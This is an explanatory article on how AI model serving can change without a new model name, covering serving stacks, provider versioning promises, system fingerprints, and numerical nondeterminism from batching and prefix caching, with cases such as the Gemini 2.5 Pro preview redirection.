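# Unannounced changes to how AI models are served, and how to detect them

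## What a model name covers and what can change without a new one

A large language model is a program that continues text. Most of its behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that a developer sets during training. Users typically don't have a copy of the weights, so they send text to a company's computers through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another) and get text back. Each request includes a model name, such as "gpt-6-sol", and users can easily assume that the name always refers to the same thing.

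A model name does not cover the serving stack, the hardware and software that turn a request into an answer. Engineers change the stack to save money, use a new chip, repair a fault or block a new form of misuse, and some of these changes affect the answers. According to *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), an engineering report on training DeepSeek's V4 models, a served model name identifies "the inference entry point, not the model version". *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compares companies that host the same open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. It lists eight items that describe what a customer buys. The model variant is only one of them, and others include the provider, the usable input length and the time of measurement.

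Their list includes price and speed. For someone who cares only about the answers, the useful unit is the served model, which means the weights and everything else that shapes an answer, including the prompt template, the arithmetic, the router, the default settings and the filters.

Developers, researchers and regulators all need the model served under a name to stay the same. A developer who has tuned an application to one model's behavior does not want it to break overnight. Li and colleagues found that older versions kept their traffic after newer ones came out, and they suggest that a version that has passed a company's own tests is worth keeping. That strategy fails if the version changes. Researchers need others to be able to repeat their measurements. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that regulators assess a model at the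 start and then assume that the API keeps serving it. To check how far such trust is justified, they queried 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one provider at one network address) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, none of which a provider confirmed.

### The path of a request

A request to a model may first reach a gateway, a company that forwards requests to many model hosts and translates between their formats. The gateway can change how it translates. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter (2026), a large gateway, ignored one of its settings for reasoning effort (how much a model thinks before it answers) on Claude 4.6 and newer models. Since that date it has passed the setting on to Anthropic, Claude's developer. An application that had been sending the setting all along could get different answers from then on, though nobody had changed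 the application or the model.

At the host, a router picks a machine for each request. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* explains that vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, scores each running copy of the model by adding four times its number of waiting requests to its number of running ones, then sends the request to the copy with the lowest score. This choice can affect the answer if the copies differ. In 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described Claude running on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, with separate pools of servers for short and very long inputs. Routing there is also "sticky", meaning follow-up requests tend to go to the same server, so one user can spend a whole conversation on a machine that another user never reaches.

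Software then wraps the user's words in other text. It puts a system prompt, which contains standing instructions, in front of them, and a prompt template adds markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. Pan and Li (2025), in *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems*, note that some applications insert many tokens that the user neither wrote nor can see. A one-line edit to this hidden text affects every conversation at once. Chauvin and colleagues report that the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt in three incidents in 2025. Two were attributed to rogue employees and the other to a bad update.

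A tokenizer cuts the combined text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. *Advanced usage*, an OpenAI documentation page, gives the example of "ChatGPT is great!", which becomes six tokens: "Chat", "G", "PT", " is", " great" and "!". Images go through a separate encoding step. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), in an entry for September 25, 2026, reports a fix for a fault in that step that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Both models kept their names, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

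Now the model itself runs, in two phases. During prefill it processes all the tokens of the prompt together. During decode it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. In every layer of the model, each token gets a key and a value, two lists of numbers that later tokens draw on. A new token has a query, a third list. The model compares the query with all the stored keys, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. In Pan and Li's notation,

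$$u = \mathrm{softmax}(q^\top K^\top)\,V,$$

where K and V hold one row for each token so far and u is the update to the new token's representation.

The earlier rows never need recomputing, so the engine stores them in what is called the KV cache. The cache grows in every layer with each token. *LLMRunner* (2026), which presents a tool for testing the performance of serving systems, reports that with many users at once the cache can reach tens of gigabytes and take up more GPU memory than anything else. Operators therefore want to shrink it.

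Providers also want to share the work of reading the weights across users. To produce one token for one user, a chip must load all the weights it holds, but the same load can serve dozens of users if the chip computes their next tokens together. The requests that a machine processes together form a batch. Older systems finished a whole batch before admitting new requests. Current ones use continuous batching, in which requests join and leave between steps, so the shape of the batch changes at every iteration (*LLM-Emu*, 2026). Large models also do not fit on one chip. Anthropic splits its models across tens of chips or more, which then have to combine their partial results.

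### From logits to a word

Each step ends with one number for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit. A higher logit means a likelier token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where z is a logit and T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the choice. A log probability is the logarithm of the probability at T = 1, and some providers return it with the answer. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens:

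| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Log probability | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " Paris" | 2.0 | 0.665 | −0.41 | 0.867 |
| " a" | 1.0 | 0.245 | −1.41 | 0.117 |
| " the" | 0.0 | 0.090 | −2.41 | 0.016 |

The sampler then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature 0, it instead takes the token with the highest logit. Two other settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Anthropic gives 0.99 and 0.999 as typical values of p.

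In the toy example, a small numerical change can alter which tokens the sampler is able to pick. With T = 1 and p = 0.9, it keeps " Paris" and " a", whose probabilities add up to 0.910, and " the" can never appear. If lower-precision arithmetic raises the lowest logit from 0.0 to 0.2, the probabilities become 0.652, 0.240 and 0.108. The top two now add up to only 0.892, so the sampler also keeps " the" and picks it about one time in nine. Although only one logit changed, all three log probabilities did, because the probabilities share a denominator. Log probabilities are therefore a sensitive way to detect changes when a provider returns them. OpenAI does not return them for GPT-6 Astra, and it does not let customers set that model's temperature or top-p.

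Finally, the engine turns the tokens back into text and stops at a length limit or an end marker. Filters may block or cut the result. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) observes that the same GPT-5 model behaves differently on Microsoft's Azure service than on OpenAI's own API, because Azure applies a default content filter that OpenAI's API lacks.

### Three kinds of change

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes by whether they occur in the model, the system around it, or the user-facing product. This helps in assigning responsibility, but it is less useful for guessing how a change will affect the answers, since quantization (storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits) and complete retraining are both model changes. To guess the effect, it is better to ask what the operator meant to keep the same.

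In a numerical change, the operator intends to change nothing, and the formula stays the same, but the rounding differs. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in 2025, shows that batch size can change this order. A different chip or a new version of the low-level routines that run on it can also change it. The differences are usually tiny, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied, because they can change which token is chosen, and that token becomes input for everything after it.

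An approximation deliberately gives up some accuracy to run faster or use less memory. Quantization and KV cache compression are examples. Anthropic once used a faster, approximate top-k routine in its TPU sampler, accepting possible errors among the least likely tokens.

A substitution puts another model or setting behind the same name. Abraham and Bucknall report that DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A provider can also change a setting without changing the weights. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium on March 4, 2026. Users found the tool less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7.

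Most stages of the path are open to more than one of these:

| Stage | What can change under the same name | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The host that gets the request; the settings that pass through | Substitution |
| Router | The type of chip | Numerical |
| | The model that answers | Substitution |
| System prompt and template | Instructions; turn markers | Substitution |
| Tokenizer and image encoder | Rules for splitting text; image processing | Substitution |
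| Computation | Low-level routines; batch size; division over chips | Numerical |
| | Fewer bits for the weights | Approximation |
| | Retrained weights | Substitution |
| KV cache | Fewer bits per entry; discarded entries | Approximation |
| Sampler | Approximate selection | Approximation |
| | Default temperature or top-p | Substitution |
| Output filters | A new filter or a new threshold | Substitution |

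The labels describe what a provider intends to serve, which may not be what it serves. In August and September 2025, routine infrastructure work at Anthropic, including an attempt to fix a rounding mismatch, introduced faults that degraded Claude's answers and led users to complain.

### What makes a change silent

A silent change is a change to the served model that systematically alters outputs and comes with neither a new version name nor notice.

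Sources differ on what counts as a "systematic" change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) frames the question as whether the model's parameters are the same at two moments, but customers cannot see the parameters, and a new system prompt does not alter them. Chauvin and colleagues instead treat two services as equivalent if they produce the same distribution of responses to every prompt. By this definition, a change is systematic if it shifts that distribution, whatever the cause. Abraham and Bucknall count only changes that "materially" affect behaviour. This excludes trivial changes, but someone has to decide what is material, and a shift too small for a chatbot user to notice may still spoil a replication. The wider definition could include almost any update to the arithmetic, but it lets people measure changes before arguing about their importance.

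A change can be silent whether or not the provider intended it. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic released a Claude Code update that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing reasoning at every later turn. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause, so it could hardly have announced the change sooner. The cut in reasoning effort earlier that month was not silent, because a message inside the product explained it.

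Several ordinary things look like a silent change from outside, most commonly chance. In the toy example, " Paris" has a probability of about two thirds, yet in ten draws it will come up five times or fewer in roughly one run out of five. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, but some variation remains. Other users' traffic determines the batch size, which affects the rounding. Thinking Machines explains that a server therefore looks random to each user even if it is perfectly deterministic given all its requests. OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration behind the model, with some answers. It warns that answers may occasionally differ even when the fingerprint and all the settings match. The differences between repeated answers when nothing in the served model has changed are called the baseline variation, and anyone who claims to have found a silent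 change has to show a shift beyond it.

Customers know when they switch to an announced new version with its own name, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Some names are aliases, which the provider may point to a newer model. OpenAI moved its alias "chat-latest" on November 24, 2026 and recorded the move in its changelog, which counts as notice even if few customers read it. A pinned version is a name, usually dated, that the provider says will keep pointing to the same model, so a change behind it is harder to excuse.

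The user may also be the cause. A reworded prompt, a new tool or a longer conversation history will change the answers of a stable model. A developer who keeps the exact text of past requests can rule this out by sending them again. Someone who works through another company's product usually cannot, because the product composes the request. The March 2026 changes to Claude Code were in the software between its users and Anthropic's API, and neither the users nor the engineers who run the API had altered anything. That software is part of the served model for a Claude Code user but not for an API customer.

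## What providers promise and disclose about version stability

Before testing a model for changes, a customer should check what the provider has promised about the exact model name in the request. The format of the name doesn't reliably show whether the version is fixed. On Anthropic's API, "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a pinned version, but "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the company dropped dates from its model names with the 4.6 generation, and that many people mistake the new names for aliases. Google has redirected a dated name to a newer model.

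### What a pinned name fixes

Anthropic promises that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". It also says that the serving stack's request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic may change under the same model ID, so "configuration" evidently excludes them. Anthropic does not define the word, and does not mention number formats, chips or the KV cache. It admits that infrastructure updates occasionally cause minor differences in behavior, and tells customers who notice a difference in a stable model that such an update is the most likely cause.

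The exception for sampling logic has mattered in practice. When Anthropic replaced its approximate top-k routine with an exact one in September 2025, it warned in a footnote to its postmortem that the sampler might treat tokens near the top-p threshold slightly differently, and that a few users might want to retune top-p.

Anthropic's documentation from the time of Claude Sonnet 4.5 promised more than the newer wording does, describing models with the same snapshot date as "identical across all platforms". The newer wording is more realistic, because customers using the same model on different platforms can have very different chances of a degraded answer. In August 2025, a routing fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. In the worst hour it affected 16% of requests on Anthropic's own service, but the share never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below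 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

Some of OpenAI's plainest statements about its API are comments by employees, including one that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded on his blog. In June 2025, after OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model, Ted Sanders, a research manager at the company, wrote, "Not quantized. Weights are the same." He added that OpenAI would give a changed model a new name in the API, and named "chatgpt-4o-latest" as an exception.

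In February 2026 an OpenAI employee wrote on the discussion site Hacker News that in the API "we don't change model weights or model behavior over time". The employee ruled out changes by time of day and changes in the weeks or months after release. The exceptions were small random differences caused by batching and hardware, bugs and outages, and unpinned models such as those ending in "latest". The employee also said that heavy load could make answers slower. Unlike Anthropic's promise, this one covers behavior, but it is a forum comment, so customers have no documentation page to watch for a change of policy.

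Google promises less, saying that its stable Gemini models "usually don't change" without listing the exceptions. It still advises most production applications to use a stable model.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the model's name doesn't specify how a host serves it. The host chooses the number format, the prompt template and the serving engine. Even the developer's own API may use one name for successive models, as DeepSeek did with "deepseek-chat". A customer therefore needs the host's settings in writing early, because providers may not confirm a change later. No provider confirmed any of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected.

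AWS's *Available models* states that the Claude Platform on AWS uses the same model names as Anthropic's API. On Bedrock, however, some Claude models need a prefix such as "us." or "global.", because AWS spreads requests for them over several regions. The full name then specifies a model and an area, and any region in that area may handle the request.

### Aliases and retired names

An alias is meant to move between models, so customers benefit from knowing which models it can point to and how much warning they will get. According to a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Models overview*, the company usually moved its aliases within a week of a new release. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before it moves a "latest" name, and it reserves the right to point that name to a preview or experimental model. Google Cloud has had a stricter rule, described in its *Model versions and lifecycle*,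 under which aliases point only to the latest stable version.

According to a copy of Google's changelog kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026), Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19, 2026 and recorded it as the model behind the alias "gemini-flash-latest". To keep its promise of two weeks' notice, Google would have had to email customers before the new model was out. Whether or not it did, customers could not test the released model before the alias moved.

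Providers eventually retire pinned versions, and can then return an error or pass requests to another model. Google Cloud's *Model versions* says that a request for a retired model typically gets a 404 ("not found") error. This breaks the application, but its owner finds out at once. If the provider redirects the request instead, the application keeps running on a model that nobody has tested it with.

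### The Gemini redirection

On May 6, 2025, Google released a preview model called "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06" and also began serving it to customers who requested the previous one, "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25". Google announced the switch that same day, near the end of its release post, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*. In it, Logan Kilpatrick (2025) wrote that the March version "now points to the most recent version", so customers did not need to do anything. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, writes that he rushed out an update to his own software to support the new name before he read that far. He disliked that a name with a clear date in it could suddenly lead to a new model.

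Other developers complained in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum. One posted an API response that showed the redirect. The application had requested the March model, but the "model_version" field named the May one. The May model also used far more thinking tokens. This developer's request had 8,920 input tokens and 17,112 tokens in total, so the model had used 8,192 tokens and hit its output limit. Another developer's requests went from taking 20 seconds to more than five minutes.

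Some participants defended Google, which had warned in its documentation that previews could change or disappear without notice. They thought it unrealistic to expect a preview to be stable. The person who started the thread accepted the warning but replied that a date in a name has no purpose if it does not identify a version. That is a strong objection, especially for published measurements, since anyone who ran a benchmark under the March name after May 6 was measuring the May model. According to the thread, the maintainers of the coding benchmark Aider had found a mistake in their cost figures for the March model and could no longer rerun that model to correct them.

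Users then looked for the March model elsewhere. Later posts in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* describe a test on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, that used a fixed random seed and a temperature of 0 and compared the text, log probabilities and token counts returned under each model name. The March and May names gave clearly different results, and the March preview matched an experimental version of the March model. The testers concluded that Google had redirected the March name on one of its services but not the other. They gave no figures, but comparing outputs was a better check than relying on the model name in the response, because users doubted that the name was accurate.

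Google announced the switch, so it was not strictly a silent change. But a customer who missed the blog post would have had to notice it in the response field or in the answers.

Google gave more warning the next time. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 deprecation notice* (2025) told developers about two weeks ahead that Google would deprecate the May preview on June 19. It recommended a newer model and did not mention a redirect. In *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a customer later complained that answers under the May name had become worse and resembled those of the production model. A reply confirmed that the name now led to "gemini-2.5-pro".

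Google now promises at least two weeks' notice before it deprecates a preview model. In 2026 it has also announced shutdowns, including one on June 25 for two image models. Customers who depend on a preview may still want to ask whether its name will return an error after the announced date.

### What reaches a changelog

OpenAI's API changelog lists new models and also changes to how requests are handled. In November 2026, OpenAI announced there that GPT-6.2 handles its earlier reasoning differently when a customer edits the beginning of a conversation. That change came with a new model name, but other changes did not. OpenAI logged a new default in its Agents API, which now shortens long conversations in the background and may use more tokens as a result. It also noted that requests for GPT-5.6 Sol tagged "priority" would automatically use a faster mode, at twice the standard price.

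Customers can see each of these changes in their settings, code or bill, but they can't see a new low-level routine or a smaller cache format there. A provider that believes such a change hasn't affected the model's behavior has no obvious reason to write an entry for it, so customers have to rely on the provider's tests.

Promises about the API do not cover consumer products. In 2023 Kilpatrick, who then worked for OpenAI, said of the models in its API, "The models are static there." Willison (2023) pointed out that this left out ChatGPT. The employee who wrote on Hacker News in February 2026 also distinguished the API from ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In those two products, the employee wrote, the company might change a tool, edit the system prompt, adjust the default thinking time or run an A/B test, in which different users get different versions. OpenAI tries to record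 such changes, but "not every small change gets logged". In an example from the same discussion, OpenAI had accidentally lowered ChatGPT's "Extended" thinking time the month before, and it restored the setting after users pointed this out.

A provider can retrain a model without changing its name. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced on August 6 that paying users would get an updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary chats, with more focused answers and fewer factual errors. The version in Codex did not change, so the same name now covered two models. OpenAI disclosed this and published a separate safety document, *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. An employee explained on Hacker News that the company renames a model in ChatGPT when the changes are big and otherwise prefers not to tire people with small ones. A result reported for "GPT-5.6 Sol" therefore needs the product and date to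 identify which model was used.

### The system fingerprint

A changelog depends on someone deciding to write an entry. OpenAI meant its "system_fingerprint" field to signal backend changes to customers with each response. It introduced the field alongside the seed, a number that a customer sends to make the random draws repeatable. Two requests with the same seed and settings should usually get the same answer. If they don't, a different fingerprint suggests that OpenAI has changed something in the backend. Microsoft likewise tells its Azure customers that repeatability is "best effort" and that they should watch the fingerprint for changes.

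In practice, the fingerprint field has been hard to use as a version number. *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes an attempt to log changes in which one model returned several fingerprints. Of four requests to "gpt-3.5-turbo", three returned the same code and one returned a different code. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI was running several configurations side by side. If so, a new code may mean only that the request reached a different group of servers.

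A customer has to collect the whole set of codes to learn anything from them. If a quarter of requests go to a second configuration, the chance of missing it in n independent requests is 0.75ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 11. For a configuration that handles 1% of requests, reaching that threshold would take 299 requests. It could take far more if sticky routing keeps sending the customer's requests to the same configuration.

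The field can also be empty. In *No system fingerprints for GPT-4-0613*, a user reports getting no code for that dated model in February 2024, though newer models returned one. A single request shows whether a model currently returns a code. If it does, the code is worth logging, and a code not seen before is a good reason to run tests. An unchanged code is only weak evidence that the served model is unchanged, because OpenAI does not promise that the code reflects every change.

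xAI describes its own version of the field more ambitiously. xAI's *Fingerprint* calls it "a version control for the backend configuration", which includes the model's parameters and the server settings. If xAI keeps to that, an unchanged code is real evidence that the stack is the same.

Customers should also log the model name in each response, because that name exposed the Gemini redirect. It exposed another substitution in February 2026, when a user reported in *Ask HN* that requests for GPT-5.3-Codex were returning the name GPT-5.2.

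### How much the wording covers

A provider can truthfully say that it does not change a model's weights and still change the cache, the sampler, the router, the default settings and the filters. The table shows how the two most detailed promises apply to changes like these.

| Change under a pinned name | Anthropic's documentation | OpenAI employee, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | Ruled out | Ruled out |
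| Weights stored with fewer bits | Ruled out if "weights" includes their number format | Ruled out |
| KV cache stored with fewer bits | Not mentioned | Ruled out if it changes behavior |
| New sampling code | Allowed | Ruled out if it changes behavior |
| New default settings | Ruled out if "configuration" includes them | Ruled out if it changes behavior |
| Different chip or batch size | Not mentioned | Small differences allowed |
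| New safety classifier | Allowed | Unclear |

A promise about a model's behavior is more useful to a customer than a promise about its weights, because it covers causes of change that nobody has thought to list, and outsiders can test behavior but cannot inspect the weights of a closed model.

Neither promise covers a model's quality at launch, so a provider that quantizes a model before release and never changes it afterward has kept both. A problem arises if the provider publishes benchmark scores from one version and later serves another that is cheaper to run.

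Anthropic's best-known statement, from a September 2025 postmortem, is that "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." This denies that Anthropic deliberately makes Claude worse at busy hours to save money, but it does not cover accidents or permanent changes made for other reasons. In the same postmortem, Anthropic reported that a routine load-balancing change on August 29 had sent more requests to the wrong servers. This misrouting unintentionally lowered quality for some users.

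Qualifying words also matter. When an OpenAI employee wrote on Hacker News that the company does not switch to "heavily quantized" models under high load, a reader asked about lightly quantized ones.

Most of these gaps can be closed by asking the provider directly, preferably in writing and before any tests begin:

- Will this exact name always refer to the same weights, and will it return an error or another model's answers after it retires?
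- In what number formats do you store the weights and the KV cache, and would you tell us before changing them?
- Are the default temperature, top-p, reasoning effort and system prompt fixed along with the name?
- Which chips, regions and partner clouds may answer our requests, and how do you check that their answers are equivalent?
- Can a filter or a router pass our request to a different model, and would the response show it?
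- Does each response carry a code for the serving configuration, and which changes would alter that code?
- Which changes do you announce, where, and how long in advance?

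## Optimizations meant to leave outputs unchanged

Serving engines use several optimizations that don't change a model's mathematics. They process many users' requests in one batch, reuse stored work when a prompt begins with text the server has already processed (prefix caching), and let a small model propose tokens for the large one to check (speculative decoding). With exact arithmetic, none of these would change the answer to a request at temperature 0, but on real chips they often do because of rounding. Getting two different answers to the same request is therefore only weak evidence of a silent change.

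### Rounding and batch size

Many models run in bf16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. Eight digits are enough for every whole number up to 256, but between 256 and 512 the format has only even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 falls exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives a different total:

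$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.$$

FP32, the common 32-bit format, has 24 significant binary digits, so whole numbers first hit this problem at 16,777,216. Chips usually keep running totals in more digits than bf16 has and round them afterward, which makes real errors smaller than the one above. But in every layer, a model adds up thousands of products for each number it computes.

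The order of these additions depends on how many requests the chip is processing. A GPU runs low-level routines, called kernels, on many cores. With a large batch, a kernel can give each core whole sums to compute. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum across several cores and then adds the partial results. In the toy example, one core adding 256, 1 and 1 in turn gets 256, but if one core holds the 256 while another adds the 1s, the total is 258. Kernels for matrix multiplication may also use different chip instructions at different batch sizes.

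Researchers have disagreed about where the randomness comes from. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute the changing order to thread scheduling, meaning which parallel task runs first. Thinking Machines rejects this explanation for language models. Its engineers ran one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. They also note that a model's normal forward pass typically has no step whose result depends on the order in which parallel tasks finish. If the variation comes from other users' traffic instead, the outputs from a hundred repeats of a request sent in a quiet minute may vary less than those from a hundred spread over a day.

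### From a near-tie to a different answer

In one near-tie that Yuan and colleagues recorded, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model chose "have" instead. The first two probabilities differ by a factor of 1.133, which is e^0.125. Neighboring bf16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so one rounding step in a logit of that size would be enough to explain the flip.

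Flips of this kind happen almost only when the top two logits are nearly tied. In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and R (2026) ran Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, in several mathematically equivalent ways and compared the texts with those from ordinary one-token-at-a-time decoding. At all 296 places where a text first departed from the ordinary one, the top two logits in the ordinary run were at most 0.375 apart. The median gap over all positions was 3.12.

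A single changed token can alter the rest of the text. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Later near-ties split the responses further, and the most common answer appeared 78 times.

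Long answers have more chances to diverge, so reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, vary the most. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In bf16, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or about three of the test's 30 problems. A model of the same size that does not reason at length had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. On a larger set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of the reasoning model's answers diverged somewhere across the 12 setups in bf16, but only 2.2% did in FP32.

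Batching can also change whether a model refuses a harmful request, though this seems to be rare. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* reports apparent changes in safety behavior in 0.51% of cases, based on automatic labels. A review of 63 candidate cases found only 17 genuine changes, and the corrected rate was 0.16%. An extension to 15 models found no general tendency for safety answers to flip more often than other answers.

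### Measuring baseline variation

Baseline variation depends on the prompt, the length of the answer, the number format and the load, so customers can't look up a single figure for it. Khan and R tested one model on one GPU. When they put prompts into batches of four, 104 of 150 answers differed from the ones the model gave when it processed each prompt alone. When they reran 60 prompts under unchanged conditions, no answers differed. A useful baseline therefore has to use the same prompts and answer lengths as the later test, with repeats at different times of day.

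A test also has to keep the input exactly the same. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that the prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight compared different prompts. This accounted for up to 37.6 percentage points of the apparent divergence between GPUs until the researchers held the date constant.

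Averaging over many questions and several runs can make a benchmark score stable even while the answer to a particular question keeps changing. Yuan and colleagues recommend doing several runs at a nonzero temperature and reporting error bars. For anyone who wants to rely on a single run at temperature 0, they recommend FP32, which an API customer can't choose.

### Batch-invariant kernels

A server operator can remove the batch effect by making every kernel add numbers in the same order at every batch size. Thinking Machines published kernels that do this in September 2025. In a standard model, only normalization, matrix multiplication and attention need the change, because only they add up long lists of numbers.

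For normalization, each row always stays on one core, even if other cores sit idle. For matrix multiplication, the engineers compiled one kernel configuration and used it for all sizes, which ran about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. Attention is harder because one request's KV cache can be too long for a single core to process quickly. A typical kernel divides the cache evenly into as many pieces as it takes to keep the chip busy, so a cache of 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant version fixes the piece size instead, so the same cache always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whatever else the chip is doing.

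With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but inference was slower. A test workload that took 26 seconds on standard vLLM took 55 seconds at first and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel, which is still 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% in SGLang, another open-source serving engine. In one of its tests, 50 trials produced up to 18 distinct outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode.

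Both engines now offer such a mode but leave it off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as a beta. It works on recent Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware, and tested models include DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists six attention backends (interchangeable implementations of the attention step), four of which also support prefix caching in this mode. SGLang can also repeat answers at nonzero temperatures if each request includes a seed.

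Batch-invariant modes do not always work as intended. vLLM has an automatic test that generates text with and without speculative decoding and requires the results to match. In *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, monishver11 reports that this test failed intermittently on Nvidia's L4 GPUs with batch invariance switched on. The mode did work in the refusal study, where standard vLLM reproduced 22 of 55 suspected label flips and the batch-invariant mode reproduced none.

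Cooper and colleagues point out that even a perfect batch-invariant kernel can give different results on two types of GPU. To prevent this, they made the order of additions depend only on problem size and avoided the GPU's specialized matrix units, whose internal rounding Nvidia does not document. The model's linear layers, which do most of its arithmetic, then gave bit-identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPU. For a provider such as Anthropic, which serves one model on chips from three companies, batch invariance would remove only part of the variation.

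Another system, LLM-42, slows only the requests that need repeatability. As Cooper and colleagues describe it, the engine generates text the fast way, regularly checks it against a replay with fixed shapes, and rolls back when the two differ. Besides helping with debugging, exact repeatability could let an auditor replay a computation as evidence of which model ran. But API customers cannot turn on any of these modes, and because the modes slow serving, providers have little commercial reason to turn them on for everyone.

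### Prefix caching

An agent (a model that works through a task by calling tools) sends its whole transcript back to the server at every step. Almost all of that text is unchanged from the previous step, so the server can avoid most of the computation by reusing the attention keys and values it has already stored. In exact arithmetic, the stored values would equal the recomputed ones.

Cached keys and values for the model's own earlier words differ from recomputed ones because decoding handles one token at a time, while a recomputation handles the same words together during prefill. Thinking Machines describes a second effect, inside attention. For example, a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens might have 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it treats the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. Without a cache, the same 128 tokens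 fill exactly four blocks, so the additions fall into different groups.

Patodiya's *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measures how prefix caching affects outputs. It uses 80 tool-use tasks of about ten requests each, run at temperature 0 with one request on the server at a time so that batch size could not affect the results. With prefix caching off, a second run reproduced every token and log probability in all ten combinations of engine, model and number format. With caching on, between 36.2% and 91.2% of tasks diverged from the uncached run.

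Quantization made the effect larger. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B on the engine llama.cpp, caching changed 36.2% of tasks with 16-bit weights and 75.0% with 4-bit weights. The order of tasks affects what is in the cache, and this experiment used only one order. Patodiya then switched off a second llama.cpp cache and repeated the experiment with ten random orders, which gave averages of 37.4% and 82.5%.

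Quantization probably increased divergence mainly by enlarging the difference between cached and recomputed numbers, rather than by producing more near-ties. Near-ties became only about 1.2 times as common, but the typical shift in the gap between the top two logits grew from 0.028 with 16-bit weights to 0.16 with 4-bit weights. Patodiya also converted the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit file, keeping their rounded values but running them through the 16-bit kernels, and the share of changed tasks fell to 33.4%. Most of the extra divergence therefore came from llama.cpp's arithmetic for quantized weights, and another engine might behave differently.

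Single requests were much more stable than whole tasks. With 16-bit weights, caching changed 3.5% of answers to individual school mathematics questions. Ten independent requests, each with a 3.5% chance of changing, would have about a 30% chance of at least one change. That is not far from the 37.4% for whole tasks, but the two workloads are too different for an exact comparison.

The changed answers were not noticeably worse. Out of 1,300 mathematics answers across five configurations, caching turned 13 from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong, which is consistent with chance. The tool-use tasks were too hard for these models, so the results don't show whether caching affected success.

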